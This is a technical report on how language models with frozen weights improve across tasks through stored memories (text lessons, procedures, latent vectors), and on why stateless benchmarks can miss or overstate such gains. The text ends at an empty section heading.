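# How Language Models with Fixed Weights Learn from Their Own Past Tasks, and Why Standard Evaluations May Miss It

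## How a model with fixed weights can learn from its own tasks

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training and usually doesn't change after release. A model with fixed weights (many papers say "frozen") processes a given input the same way no matter how long it has been in use. But if the software around the model saves something from each task and adds it to the model's input on later tasks, the whole system can get better or worse at its work without any change to the model. Most research on this concerns agents, which are systems where the model takes actions such as clicking through websites, running code or playing a game, sees the results and decides what to do next.

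In an example from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model in a text-based simulated house had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers and then reached desk 1, which had both a mug and a lamp. It took the mug to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. After it failed, the system had it write a short note about the attempt, which recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second try, with the note in its input, the model went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp, completing the task. In the note, the model had blamed its failure on looking for the mug before the lamp. This diagnosis was wrong, since the successful run also took the mug first. The note helped because it gave the lamp's location.

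With notes like this one and up to a dozen tries at each task, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks. Without notes, it stopped improving after six or seven tries. But these were retries of the same task in the same room, and a note about where a lamp is in one house doesn't help in another. Most later systems attempt the harder problem of saving something from one task that helps with a different one.

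### The loop in symbols

Write $x_t$ for the t-th task, $y_t$ for what the model does in response, and $M_t$ for the memory store, which is whatever the system has kept from earlier tasks. One turn of the loop is then:

$$m_t = R(x_t, M_t)$$

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y \mid x_t, m_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, y_t, f_t)$$

Retrieval, $R$, picks items $m_t$ from the store $M_t$ that look useful for the present task. The model, with weights $\theta$, draws its answer from a probability distribution that depends on the task and those items. An update rule, $U$, takes the old store, the task, the answer and any feedback $f_t$, and produces the store for the next task. The model learns through these changes to the store, while $\theta$ stays fixed.

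The update can be elaborate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, split it into two operations: one forms candidate entries from what happened, and the other merges them into the store, where it may combine duplicates, settle contradictions or throw entries out. It can also be trivial. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, simply append each new case, a triple of situation, action and reward. They write the probability that their agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ as

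$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\, p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

where $\mu$ is the chance that retrieval picks case $c$, and $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the fixed model's chance of choosing $a$ when it has $c$ in front of it.

A hypothetical example shows how an agent's behaviour can change while its model's weights stay fixed. Suppose the store holds a single case, and with that case in its input the model picks the right action 20% of the time. One task later, the store also holds a more relevant case, with which the model is right 90% of the time. If retrieval picks the new case 80% of the time and the old one otherwise, the agent's success rate rises from 20% to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. The model would have been right 90% of the time from the start if the new case had been in its input.

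The method can therefore only draw out what a model can already do with a good hint. Shinn and colleagues used reflection notes to raise GPT-4's score on a standard set of Python problems from 80% to 91%. The much weaker starchat-beta solved 26% with or without the notes.

*Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026) models the agent as a Markov process, one whose next step depends only on its present state. This works only if the state includes the store, $M_t$, as well as the situation. Predicting what such a system will do therefore requires knowing $M_t$ as well as which model it runs on.

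Sometimes only the language model has fixed weights. Zhou and colleagues, for example, use reinforcement learning to train the retrieval policy $\mu$ to prefer cases that earned reward. The best policy in their derivation picks each case with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the expected long-run reward from using that case and $\alpha$ sets how much variety to allow. A small network, whose weights do change as it learns, estimates $Q$ from past uses of the case in similar situations.

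### Three things it resembles

Ordinary training changes $\theta$ itself. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to avoid this: training takes a lot of computing, it can narrow what the model does well, and outsiders cannot do it when the developer keeps the weights private. After a round of training, the developer can test the new model for safety before anyone uses it, but a memory store can change on the customer's side after every task without anyone checking the change.

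Document lookup, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, also adds stored text to the model's input, often with the same search software. In the classic form, someone else wrote the documents and the agent's work doesn't change them, whereas an agent's memory store fills up with the results of its own actions. Hu and colleagues concede that the line has blurred as lookup systems have begun to update themselves, but we can still distinguish the two here by whether doing a task changes what the system will retrieve on the next one.

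Within a single conversation, a model can use anything said earlier because the earlier text is still in its input. This working context is cleared when the task ends. Learning, as this report uses the word, starts with whatever information remains after that.

### What the systems keep

Stored experience comes in four main forms. A raw record is the log of what the model saw and did on one task. A lesson is a sentence or paragraph of advice that the model has written from such records. A procedure gives steps to repeat, either in words or as a program the agent can run. Latent memory consists of vectors, which are lists of numbers in the model's internal space that no person can read; a later section describes a mathematics solver that trains such vectors. Many systems also turn their text entries into vectors to search them, but the model still receives text. In *From Storage to Experience*,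 Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) see a historical shift from raw records towards rules that cover many tasks in far fewer words. Such rules are attractive because raw records are long and full of dead ends. In one question-answering test, Shinn and colleagues found that an agent given a written reflection along with its latest raw record scored 8 percentage points higher than one given the record alone.

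*Reflexion* kept the last one to three notes on a task the agent had failed. Two months later, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft and store each program that worked, such as one for crafting a stone shovel, with a description the agent could use to find it again. *ExpeL* kept raw records of successful attempts, along with a running list of general insights from successes and failures. Each insight starts with a count of two, which the model raises or lowers through later votes and edits, and an insight is removed if its count falls to zero. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stored routines for using websites, replacing specifics such as "dry cat food" with a blank for any product name, and the agent built longer routines from shorter ones. In 2025, *Memento* returned to storing individual cases, including failures, and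 focused on choosing among them. A month later, *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stored strategies drawn from both successes and failures, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the reasoning itself.

An experiment with the Minecraft agent shows that its program library holds what it has learned. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and set it four new tasks, but let it keep the library. It completed all four tasks in each of three attempts, and took about 19 rounds of prompting to make a diamond pickaxe. Without the library, it made the pickaxe in two of three attempts and took about 36 rounds. They then gave the library to a different agent, AutoGPT, which had failed every attempt at all four tasks. With the library, AutoGPT succeeded in four of twelve attempts. The samples are tiny, but the library one agent had built helped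 another complete tasks it had failed before.

Memory can improve performance, but it doesn't always. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, Ouyang and colleagues found that their strategies raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% without memory to 48.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. They also tested the older workflow method on the same tasks. It helped Gemini, but Claude's success rate fell to 40.8%, slightly below its rate without memory.

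### Where the feedback comes from

The update rule needs a signal of whether the task went well. The best signal is the outcome, such as whether the program crashed or the lamp came on. A person may also correct the agent, as when a programmer points out that it used the wrong build command. When neither is available, the model judges its own work. *Agent Workflow Memory* and *ReasoningBank* both rely on this method, using a model to read the record of a finished task and label it a success or a failure.

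The main weakness of this kind of learning is that the model may misjudge its own work. Shinn and colleagues had their programming agent write its own tests. On one benchmark, only 1.4% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, and the method helped a good deal. On another, 16.3% were wrong, and the agent scored 77%, below plain GPT-4's 80%. On 50 hard problems in Rust, plain GPT-4 scored 60% and the agent with tests and reflection scored 68%. When the agent reflected without tests, it scored only 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already right and made harmful edits. In a system that carries lessons forward, a wrong verdict can also affect later tasks. The workflow method turns whatever the judge calls a success into a routine for later use, even if the attempt actually failed.

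### Memory in current products

Memory across tasks is now an ordinary product feature. ChatGPT has had it since April 2024, at first as a list of facts, most of which users had asked it to remember. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also reviewed past chats and written up what seems useful since 2025, and in 2026 the company rebuilt the feature around that process, starting with paying users in the United States. Many of these memories are about the user (a diet, a camera, a trip to Singapore). Coding agents come closer to learning from tasks. By default, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code writes itself notes on build commands, debugging insights and its user's corrections, and loads up to 200 lines of them into every session. OpenAI's Codex turns earlier work into files of recurring workflows and known pitfalls. According to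 the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Memories*, this feature was off by default and had been unavailable at launch in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. It has separate switches for using old memories and generating new ones, so a tester could freeze a memory snapshot and examine it. For companies that build their own agents, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory store with an audit log and a way to roll back changes. It also cites a claim of 97% fewer first-pass errors from one customer, Rakuten, but this is a testimonial, not an experimental result. In May 2026, according to *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic added a research preview of a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and curates the store so that agents improve over time.

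### How a stateless evaluation works

The usual way to test a model is a stateless evaluation, which prevents the loop. For each task, the tester starts a clean copy of the environment and gives the model an empty context and no memory store. The model works on the task, and a fixed checker marks the result. The tester then discards the environment and context before starting the next task. The score is the share of tasks passed.

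Resetting the agent between tasks makes its score easier to interpret and reproduce. If no task can affect another, a pass rate $p$ over $n$ tasks has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 2.2 percentage points for 500 tasks and a 50% pass rate. A reader can use this to judge whether a three-point lead means much. The formula doesn't hold when the agent keeps a memory store across tasks, because one bad lesson from task 3 may make a dozen later tasks fail together. Resetting also lets another laboratory run the tasks in any order, or all at once on a hundred machines, and it should get the same score apart from chance. An agent with memory has to do the tasks one after another, and its result on task 40 depends on how the first 39 went.

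Memory can also make comparisons between models unfair. Many benchmarks contain near-duplicate tasks, and a system that remembers the first can solve the rest more easily. WebArena builds many of its tasks from shared templates, so Wang and colleagues checked how much this helped their workflow method. On the full benchmark, their agent scored 35.5%, compared with 15.0% for a version without workflows. On a subset with only one task per template, the scores were 33.2% and 20.5%. Most of the benefit carried over to new kinds of tasks, but a comparison that let only one system remember would have mixed that benefit with the gain from near-duplicates.

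A stateless score therefore measures the system at $M_0$, when the store is empty. A customer who has used a coding agent every day for six months is using the same weights $\theta$, but with a store $M_t$ that did not exist when the tester ran the benchmark.

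## Written lessons: a simulated bank's service agent

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tests what a memory store does by running a stateless benchmark, customer service at an invented bank, without emptying the store between attempts. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. Its memory store started empty, and whatever the agent wrote after one attempt, or trial, was available in the next.

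*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the simulated bank. Its rules are spread over 698 documents, which the agent has to search while it talks to a customer played by another language model. An average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes nine or ten tool calls. Some tools are described only in the documents, so the agent has to find the right document before it can use them. After the conversation, a program compares the bank's database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and a single wrong entry fails the task. In March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of tasks on a single try. Even when models were given exactly the right documents, the best passed only 39.7%. Models have since improved, and at the start of December 2026 the top score listed on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%.

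Tablan and colleagues tested Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. In every condition the agent could search the policy documents by keyword, and in the no-memory baseline it had nothing else. In the verdict condition, the agent also learned after each conversation whether the database had ended up correct. In the correction condition, the agent received the verdict and, after a failed trial, the full list of actions that would have succeeded. To save money, the researchers did not test Sonnet in the verdict condition. The agent attempted all 97 tasks once before attempting any of them again.

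### From a failed request to a stored rule

A sample task from Shi and colleagues can show how a lesson forms. Yuki Nakamura, a customer, wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. The bank's protocol tells the agent to check for open disputes and replacement cards, get a $75 balance paid off, look for earlier attempts to keep the customer, and log the reason for leaving. Since Nakamura has had the card for three years, the agent should then offer to waive the fee for a year. Nakamura will accept the waiver if the agent offers it, but doesn't know to ask for it.

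Suppose the agent forgets the offer and closes the card. In the correction condition, the test software then gives it a reflection turn with the conversation, the verdict, the correct actions and a list of where its actions differed. The agent has to write a rule in WHEN–THEN form, such as this hypothetical one: WHEN a long-standing customer wants to close a card over the annual fee, THEN apply the fee-waiver flag with expiry date 11/14/2026 and reason "loyalty_benefit". The agent is instructed to copy tool names, amounts and dates exactly and to blank out only the customer's identity. If the rule lacks a decisive value, the software does not save it and lists what is missing.

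On the next trial, Nakamura calls again and uses somewhat different words. The system reminds the agent to search its memory but doesn't insert the rule automatically, so the agent has to compose a query from what the customer has said so far. If the search finds the rule, the agent must either follow it or state why it doesn't apply. In the update loop, the search is the retrieval step and the reflection is the update.

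In the verdict condition, the agent is never shown the correct actions. After a failure, it may store only a warning, such as not to close the card in that situation, and its instructions forbid guessing what it should have done. After a success, it stores the actions that worked. It must therefore find a solution itself before it can store one.

### What each kind of feedback was worth

| Model and condition | Passed on first trial (of 97) | Success over all four trials | Tasks passed at least once | Hold rate |
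|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6 | 6.4% | 13 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 5 | 10.3% | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 9 | 17.0% | 32 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 22 | 24.8% | 40 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 26 | 39.7% | 62 | 0.83 |

Verdicts raised Mistral's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The 95% intervals for these gains are 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points with verdicts and 5.7 to 15.7 with corrections. Sonnet gained 14.9 points from corrections, so memory doesn't only help weak models.

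The gains appeared between trials, as they should if the store caused them. With corrections, Mistral passed 9 tasks on the first trial, then 18, 16 and 23 on the next three. With verdicts, it rose from 5 to 14, while the baseline stayed flat. Sonnet rose from 26 to 48.

Tablan and colleagues also report that corrections "converted" 22 of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, while verdicts converted five. Their published task-by-task results suggest that the figure of 22 overstates how much the agent learned. Only four of these tasks show the pattern expected from learning, a failure followed by three passes. Thirteen passed once in four trials. Three passed on the first trial, before the agent had received any correction for them, so some of the 84 had probably failed in the baseline by chance. A second run without memory would likely have converted a few too. The rise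 in successful conversations, from 25 to 66 out of 388, is better evidence.

Tablan and colleagues measure retention by the hold rate, shown in the last column of the table. This is the chance that an agent passes a task on one trial given that it passed the same task on the trial before. The agent given only verdicts had a higher hold rate (0.88) than the agent given corrections (0.65), perhaps because it stores solutions it found itself.

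But an agent with no memory at all also has a hold rate, because it tends to pass the same easy tasks every time. If $p_i$ is its chance of passing task $i$, its expected hold rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

An agent that remembers nothing would still have a hold rate of 1 if it had two tasks, one that it always passes and one that it always fails. Mistral scored 0.61 without memory, so its 0.65 with corrections is little evidence of retention. The 0.88 is higher, but it is based on only 26 passes that were followed by another trial, and 22 of those were on tasks that the baseline also solved at least once. Its interval (0.75 to 1.00) overlaps the baseline's (0.25 to 0.83). The evidence is stronger for Sonnet, where corrections raised the hold rate by 0.13, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.26.

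### Pass^k when trials affect each other

The benchmark's usual score is pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced for an earlier version with shops and airlines. It is the chance that an agent passes the same task on all of $k$ independent trials, averaged over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, asks for only one success in $k$.) If an agent passed a task on $c$ out of $n$ recorded trials, the task contributes

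$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ trials in which every picked trial was a pass.

For an agent without memory, repeating each task measures reliability. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in *τ-knowledge* that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the banking tasks on a single try and 20.6% on all four. If every task had the same 37.4% chance, the model would pass all four tries only about 2% of the time, so it must be much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

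With a memory store, the trials are no longer independent. A task with one failure followed by three passes contributes 0.75 to pass^1, 0.5 to pass^2, 0.25 to pass^3 and 0 to pass^4. The formula doesn't depend on the order of the results, so an agent that learns after one failure gets the same score as one that passes three times and then fails.

Pass^4 requires a pass on the first trial, when the store holds no lesson about that task. Learning can therefore help an agent keep passing a task, but it can't make up for a failed first trial. All three Mistral conditions scored 3.1% on pass^4, or three tasks out of 97. Corrections led the baseline by 10.6 points at pass^1, 5.3 at pass^2, 2.3 at pass^3 and zero at pass^4. Tablan and colleagues explain this, and warn that only their no-memory scores are comparable with public leaderboards.

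### Exchanging the stores

In a second experiment, each model used a snapshot of the memory store that the other had built with corrections. It could search the snapshot but not add to it. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Sonnet's store, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's.

Mistral did better with Sonnet's lessons than with its own, which gave it an average pass rate of 17.0%. Part of the difference comes from the experiment's design, because Mistral's own average includes a first trial with no lessons about the task, whereas Sonnet's store of lessons was full from the start. By its fourth trial with its own lessons, Mistral's pass rate was 23.7%.

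The exchange could have gone badly. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemCollab* that lessons written by one model may not suit another, because they mix what matters for the task with the writer's own habits and shortcuts. Tablan and colleagues got a better result and take it as a sign that the stores hold general knowledge of the tasks rather than cached answers. The result doesn't distinguish between the two, because cached answers would also work for any model that can read them.

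Task 015 illustrates the problem. Sonnet failed it in all four trials with corrections, so its store can't contain a rule learned from succeeding at the task. Mistral also failed all four trials without memory, but passed all four with Sonnet's store. It most likely succeeded because Sonnet had written down the correct action sequence, which the test had supplied.

### Recall or learning?

After the agent had been told how to do a task, it got the same task again. Only the wording of the conversation changes between trials, while the customer's name, the $75 balance, the database and the simulated date stay the same. In the hypothetical fee-waiver rule, the expiry date of 14 November 2026 is correct because every trial takes place on 14 November 2025. A real customer who calls in March would need a different date, so a rule that copies the old one would be wrong.

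On an ordinary leaderboard, this would count as leakage. In December 2025, Princeton removed an agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test set.

Tablan and colleagues reply that the agent still has to recognise the situation from a fresh conversation, using a rule with no names in it, and that they set out to study recurring requests. This reply has some merit. Mistral received the correct actions for all 88 tasks it failed on the first trial but passed only 12 of them on the second, so having lessons drawn from the answers was not enough for it to pass most of the tasks. Service desks also see the same problems repeatedly, although usually from different customers with different balances. The experiment has no condition that changes these details, and none that just gives the agent the old action sequence,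 so it can't show how much the written rules add to plain recall. The objection applies less to the verdict condition, where nobody supplied the answers, but the gain there was also much smaller.

The order of the trials provides a small, unplanned test of whether lessons help with tasks the agent has never seen. By the time the agent first tried the last tasks, the store already held lessons from most of the others. If those lessons carried over, first-trial scores should have beaten the baseline. On first trials, Mistral passed nine tasks with corrections and five with verdicts, compared with six without memory. Sonnet passed 26 with memory and 22 without. Differences of this size can easily be luck, and the agent had few lessons to draw on for the earliest tasks, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Tablan and colleagues suspect that each banking task depends on its own decisive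 rule, so lessons from one task help little with another.

As evidence of breadth, they cite their earlier work on programming, *Smarter Together* (Tablan, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o attempt data-science problems from a collection called DS-1000, compare its answers with the reference solutions and write hints. They then tested three other models on DS-1000, with another language model grading the code from 1 to 5. The smallest model's average rose from 4.23 to 4.89, and the strongest model's from 4.78 to 4.83. The paper describes no held-out problems, and the memory store contained about 34,000 pieces of software documentation as well as the hints, so this isn't much evidence that experience transfers to new tasks either.

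Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026), in *EvoSkill v2*, ran a better test on the same banking benchmark. They kept 70 tasks and split them into 19 for training, 20 for validation and 31 held out, with related tasks always in the same group. Claude Haiku 5.5 attempted each training task several times. A second agent running on the same model read the records and rewrote a folder of instructions over several rounds. The instructions raised Haiku's pass rate on the held-out tasks by up to 21.5 percentage points, so written lessons from some banking tasks can help with others. When the second agent saw only whether each attempt had passed, without the training answers, training scores rose far more than validation scores, which suggests that many of its instructions fitted only the tasks they came from.

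Testing on the tasks that built the store is still common. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) does so in its main experiments. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), who work for Zep AI, another company that sells agent memory, do the same in *Learning by Doing*. They gave weaker models written procedures from a stronger model's successful runs. Pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points on three benchmarks, including the banking one, with the gains mostly on tasks the stronger model had solved. They state that these benchmarks don't test transfer to new tasks. Testing on separate tasks isn't hard to arrange. For the retail, airline and telecom versions of the benchmark, *MemComposer* (2026) builds its memory from the official training tasks and reports results only on the 100 test tasks.

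### Perfect feedback, and a vendor's test

The verdicts and corrections in the banking experiment were never wrong, because they came from the benchmark's answer file. At a real bank, feedback may arrive late or not at all, and a colleague's correction may be mistaken. A mistaken correction would be hard to remove, because the agent stores each correction under the title "VERIFIED RULE", and its instructions forbid it to weaken or contradict such a rule later, or to mark one down for being too strict. The memory system has functions that could catch bad rules, such as trust scores and a process that reconciles conflicts, but Tablan and colleagues did not study noisy feedback.

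All three work for The Memory Company (Memco), which Taylor co-founded and which makes the memory system they tested. They have released their software and data, so others can rerun the experiment. A rerun would be useful even without any suspicion of bias, because each condition ran only once. The intervals account for the choice of tasks, but not for how much the results might change if the agent wrote different lessons early in a second run.

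## Stored vectors: a mathematics solver

The banking agent stored its lessons as sentences, so a supervisor could open the file and correct a bad one. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi, 2026) describes a mathematics solver that stores vectors instead, using a method called Experiential Latent Memory (ELM). After each problem, the system keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a small set of vectors on its own attempts, without an answer key. It can then place those vectors in front of a later problem.

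### Soft prompts

Before a language model processes text, it looks up a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. An ordinary prompt can use only the vectors in that lookup table. A soft prompt is a short run of extra vectors that can take any values, including ones that match no word. The model receives them in front of the text, as

$$[p_1,\dots,p_k,\; e(x_1),\dots,e(x_n)]$$

where $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the extra vectors and $e(x_1)$ to $e(x_n)$ are the ordinary vectors for the input's $n$ tokens. Training calculates how a small change to each number in the extra vectors would affect the model's output, then moves those numbers towards better outputs. It leaves the weights alone.

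*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) tested this on eight language-understanding tasks. With a model of 11 billion weights, soft prompts matched the scores from retraining the whole model, with over 20,000 times fewer numbers to train. Those soft prompts were trained on labelled examples, whereas ELM has only one problem and no answer to learn from.

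### How the solver makes and uses a memory

ELM replaces the missing answer with a vote, an idea from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*. The model writes eight solutions to the same problem. The most common final answer counts as correct, so solutions that reach it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The training method then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

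Suppose five of the eight solutions end in 42. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so those five get +0.77 and the other three get −1.29. Training adjusts the vectors to make solutions like those five more likely and solutions like the other three less likely. If all eight agree, every reward equals the mean and the vote provides no training signal. The solver therefore learns most from problems on which the model's answers are split.

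Each memory consists of 20 vectors, which together contain about 0.001% as many numbers as the model has weights. They start as the vectors for words in the problem, and the system adjusts them over ten training steps before storing them. Making memories for 500 problems took about a day on one high-end graphics processor.

For each new problem, the system retrieves the closest memory. One version averages the problem's word vectors and looks for the memory that points in the most similar direction. Another compares the model's internal activity at every layer. Both always return a memory, even if the best match is poor. The model then answers the problem twice, once with the memory and once without. If the answers differ, a verifier chooses between them. The verifier is a separate model with 7 billion weights, trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions. The system makes a memory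 of the new problem only after answering it, so no memory can help with the problem it came from. This avoids the main weakness of the banking experiment, where the agent got the same tasks again.

### How much the memories helped

Dorovatas and colleagues tested two small models from 2024, the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B and the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, AMC23 has 40 from an American school competition, and AIME24 has 30 from a harder one. The ranges for latent memory cover results from both ways of retrieving it.

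| Model and method | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no memory | 45% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Llama, no memory, two answers and verifier | not tested | 25% | 4.2% |
| Llama, raw past solutions | 46.3% | 21.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama, written strategies | 42.7% | 24.2% | 3.3% |
| Llama, latent memory and verifier | 50.7–51.4% | 23.3–26% | 6.7–7.8% |
| Qwen, no memory | 67% | 50% | 10% |
| Qwen, no memory, two answers and verifier | not tested | 57% | 16% |
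| Qwen, raw past solutions | not reported | 38.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen, written strategies | not reported | 37.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen, latent memory and verifier | 72.5–72.6% | 56–62.5% | 12–13% |

ELM beat the plain model on every test, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because ELM also gets two attempts at each problem and a verifier to choose between them. When Dorovatas and colleagues gave a model without memory the same two attempts and verifier, most of the gain on the two small tests, AMC23 and AIME24, disappeared. On AIME24, Qwen did better without memory (16%) than with it (12 to 13%). One problem is worth 2.5 percentage points on AMC23 and 3.3 on AIME24, so none of these differences is much more than two problems. The paper also reports two different scores for plain Qwen on AMC23, 50% and 55%. The gains of 5 to 6 points on MATH500 are less likely to be luck, but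 the paper has no verifier-only comparison for that test, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the memories.

The verifier also makes the comparison with text harder to interpret. Showing the model the raw text of a similar past solution barely helped Llama and lowered Qwen's AMC23 score from 50% to 38.3%. ReasoningBank, the written-strategy method from the first section, did no better overall. Dorovatas and colleagues conclude that a single piece of reasoning text is too specific to help with other problems, and that a memory has to be trained. They may be right, but they describe no verifier for the text methods, which had no way to discard bad advice. They also tested a method that reuses the model's internal vectors from past solutions without training, and it scored 16.7% on AIME24 with Qwen, higher than ELM.

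ELM also scored higher on MATH500 than training all of the model's weights by majority vote, which brought Qwen only to 67.2%. But Zuo and colleagues, who introduced that training method, reached 83.4% with the same model and test. On AIME24 they reached 40.2%, twice what Dorovatas and colleagues got from full training. ELM therefore beat a scaled-down version of full training, which drew eight solutions per vote instead of the 64 that Zuo and colleagues used.

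To test whether memories transfer, Dorovatas and colleagues used memories from AMC23 on AIME24, and memories from AIME24 on AMC23. Both scores were higher than the plain model's. This is better evidence of transfer than retesting on the same problems, but both tests are American competition mathematics, and the comparison again leaves out the verifier-only model.

### Memories that did harm

In a separate experiment, Dorovatas and colleagues tested individual memories on whole problem sets, with no retrieval and no verifier. For Llama on MATH500, their selected memories left the average score at exactly 45%. They also calculated that a perfect judge, which always picks the right answer if the model finds it with or without the memory, would score 55.4%. These figures imply that the memories corrected answers to 10.4% of the problems and spoiled answers to another 10.4%, so about 100 of the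 500 results changed while the average stayed the same.

On AMC23, Dorovatas and colleagues looked at the five best memories for each model. Among the problems where such a memory changed the result, it turned a right answer into a wrong one 18.5% of the time for Qwen and 21.6% for Llama. Weaker memories presumably did worse. The researchers suspect that wrong majority votes produced many of the harmful memories, but they found no simple statistic that predicted which memories would be useful.

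Choosing memories by similarity is also unreliable. Another version of the system stored each memory as a small set of weight changes instead of a soft prompt, and it did no better than the plain model. Three of these memories accounted for about 72% of all retrievals on AMC23. One had no effect on the overall score, one improved the result on a single problem, and the third made the model worse.

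### LatentEvolve: reusing corrections

*LatentEvolve* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reuses the direction in which training moved the vectors on similar problems, whereas ELM places an old memory in front of a new problem unchanged. The model first writes an ordinary solution, and the system takes the first 15 vectors from the model's internal processing as starting vectors, $z_{\text{base}}$. It then trains these vectors by trial and error, which gives $z^*$. It stores both so that it can later calculate the correction, $\Delta z = z^* - z_{\text{base}}$.

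For a new problem $i$, the system finds the most similar past problems and shifts the new starting vectors by a weighted sum of their corrections:

$$z_{0,i} = z_{\text{base},i} + \sum_j \alpha_j\,\Delta z_j, \qquad \alpha_j \propto \exp(S_{ij})$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the new problem and past problem $j$, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Take a hypothetical case with a single vector of two numbers. The new problem starts at (1.0, 2.0). On past problem A, with similarity 0.9, refinement moved the vector from (2.0, 1.0) to (2.6, 0.7), a correction of (0.6, −0.3). On problem B, with similarity 0.2, it moved the vector from (0.5, 3.0) to (0.8, 3.6), a correction of (0.3, 0.6). If the weights add up to 1, A gets about 0.67 and B gets 0.33. The new starting point is then

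$$(1.0,\,2.0) + 0.67\,(0.6,\,-0.3) + 0.33\,(0.3,\,0.6) \approx (1.5,\,2.0)$$

Both corrections increased the first number, so it rises. They changed the second in opposite directions, and those changes cancel out. B has half as much influence as A despite being far less similar, because the exponential of a number between −1 and 1 doesn't vary much.

The system refines this starting point for up to ten rounds. In each round, the model writes eight answers and scores them itself. If the final average score is at least 0.5, the system stores the result. After every 200 problems, the system trains a helper, a separate language model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the refined vectors from the starting ones. From then on, the helper adjusts each new problem's starting vectors before the system adds the corrections.

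Zhang and colleagues report that this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 55.8% to 77.6%. But the model scored 68.8% when simply asked to reason step by step, which LatentEvolve's prompt also does, so the fairer figure for the gain is about 9 points. Compared with the same step-by-step prompting, the system gained 8 points on university-level science problems and 2 on medical cases.

Removing parts of the system gives some idea of what each contributes. On the science problems, the full system scored 33.4% at its best setting, compared with 28.5% without the stored corrections and 26.6% without the helper's training. Training the helper also seemed to matter more for transfer than the stored records did. In a run with a different model, Gemma 3 12B, the first batch of stored mathematics records raised the medical score by 0.4 points, and training the helper on them added 4.5.

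### How far "without weight updates" holds

| System | What stays fixed | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| ELM | The main model and the verifier | 20 vectors for each problem, or 70,000 to 80,000 numbers |
| LatentEvolve | The main model | 15 vectors for each problem, and the helper's weights after every 200 problems |
| Zuo and colleagues' method | Nothing | The main model's weights |

Neither memory system changes the main model's weights, so deleting ELM's memories restores the original solver exactly. But ELM makes those memories with the same kind of calculation that developers use to train weights. This calculation requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send text to a company's model can't make such memories.

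In LatentEvolve, "without weight updates" is true only of the main model, because the system also trains the helper's weights. Deleting every stored record would leave what the helper learned in those weights, so to undo the learning, an operator would also have to restore an earlier copy of the helper. A memory snapshot for testing would likewise have to include the helper's weights. Removing the helper's training hurt performance more than removing the stored corrections, so a good part of LatentEvolve's improvement comes from ordinary training of a second model.

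In the version of ELM that stored small weight changes, the original weights on disk stayed the same, but the model ran with altered weights whenever the system retrieved a memory. This shows how little stored state can differ from trained weights. In practice, the difference is whether the system keeps the learned numbers separate and can remove them.

### Rewarding a wrong majority

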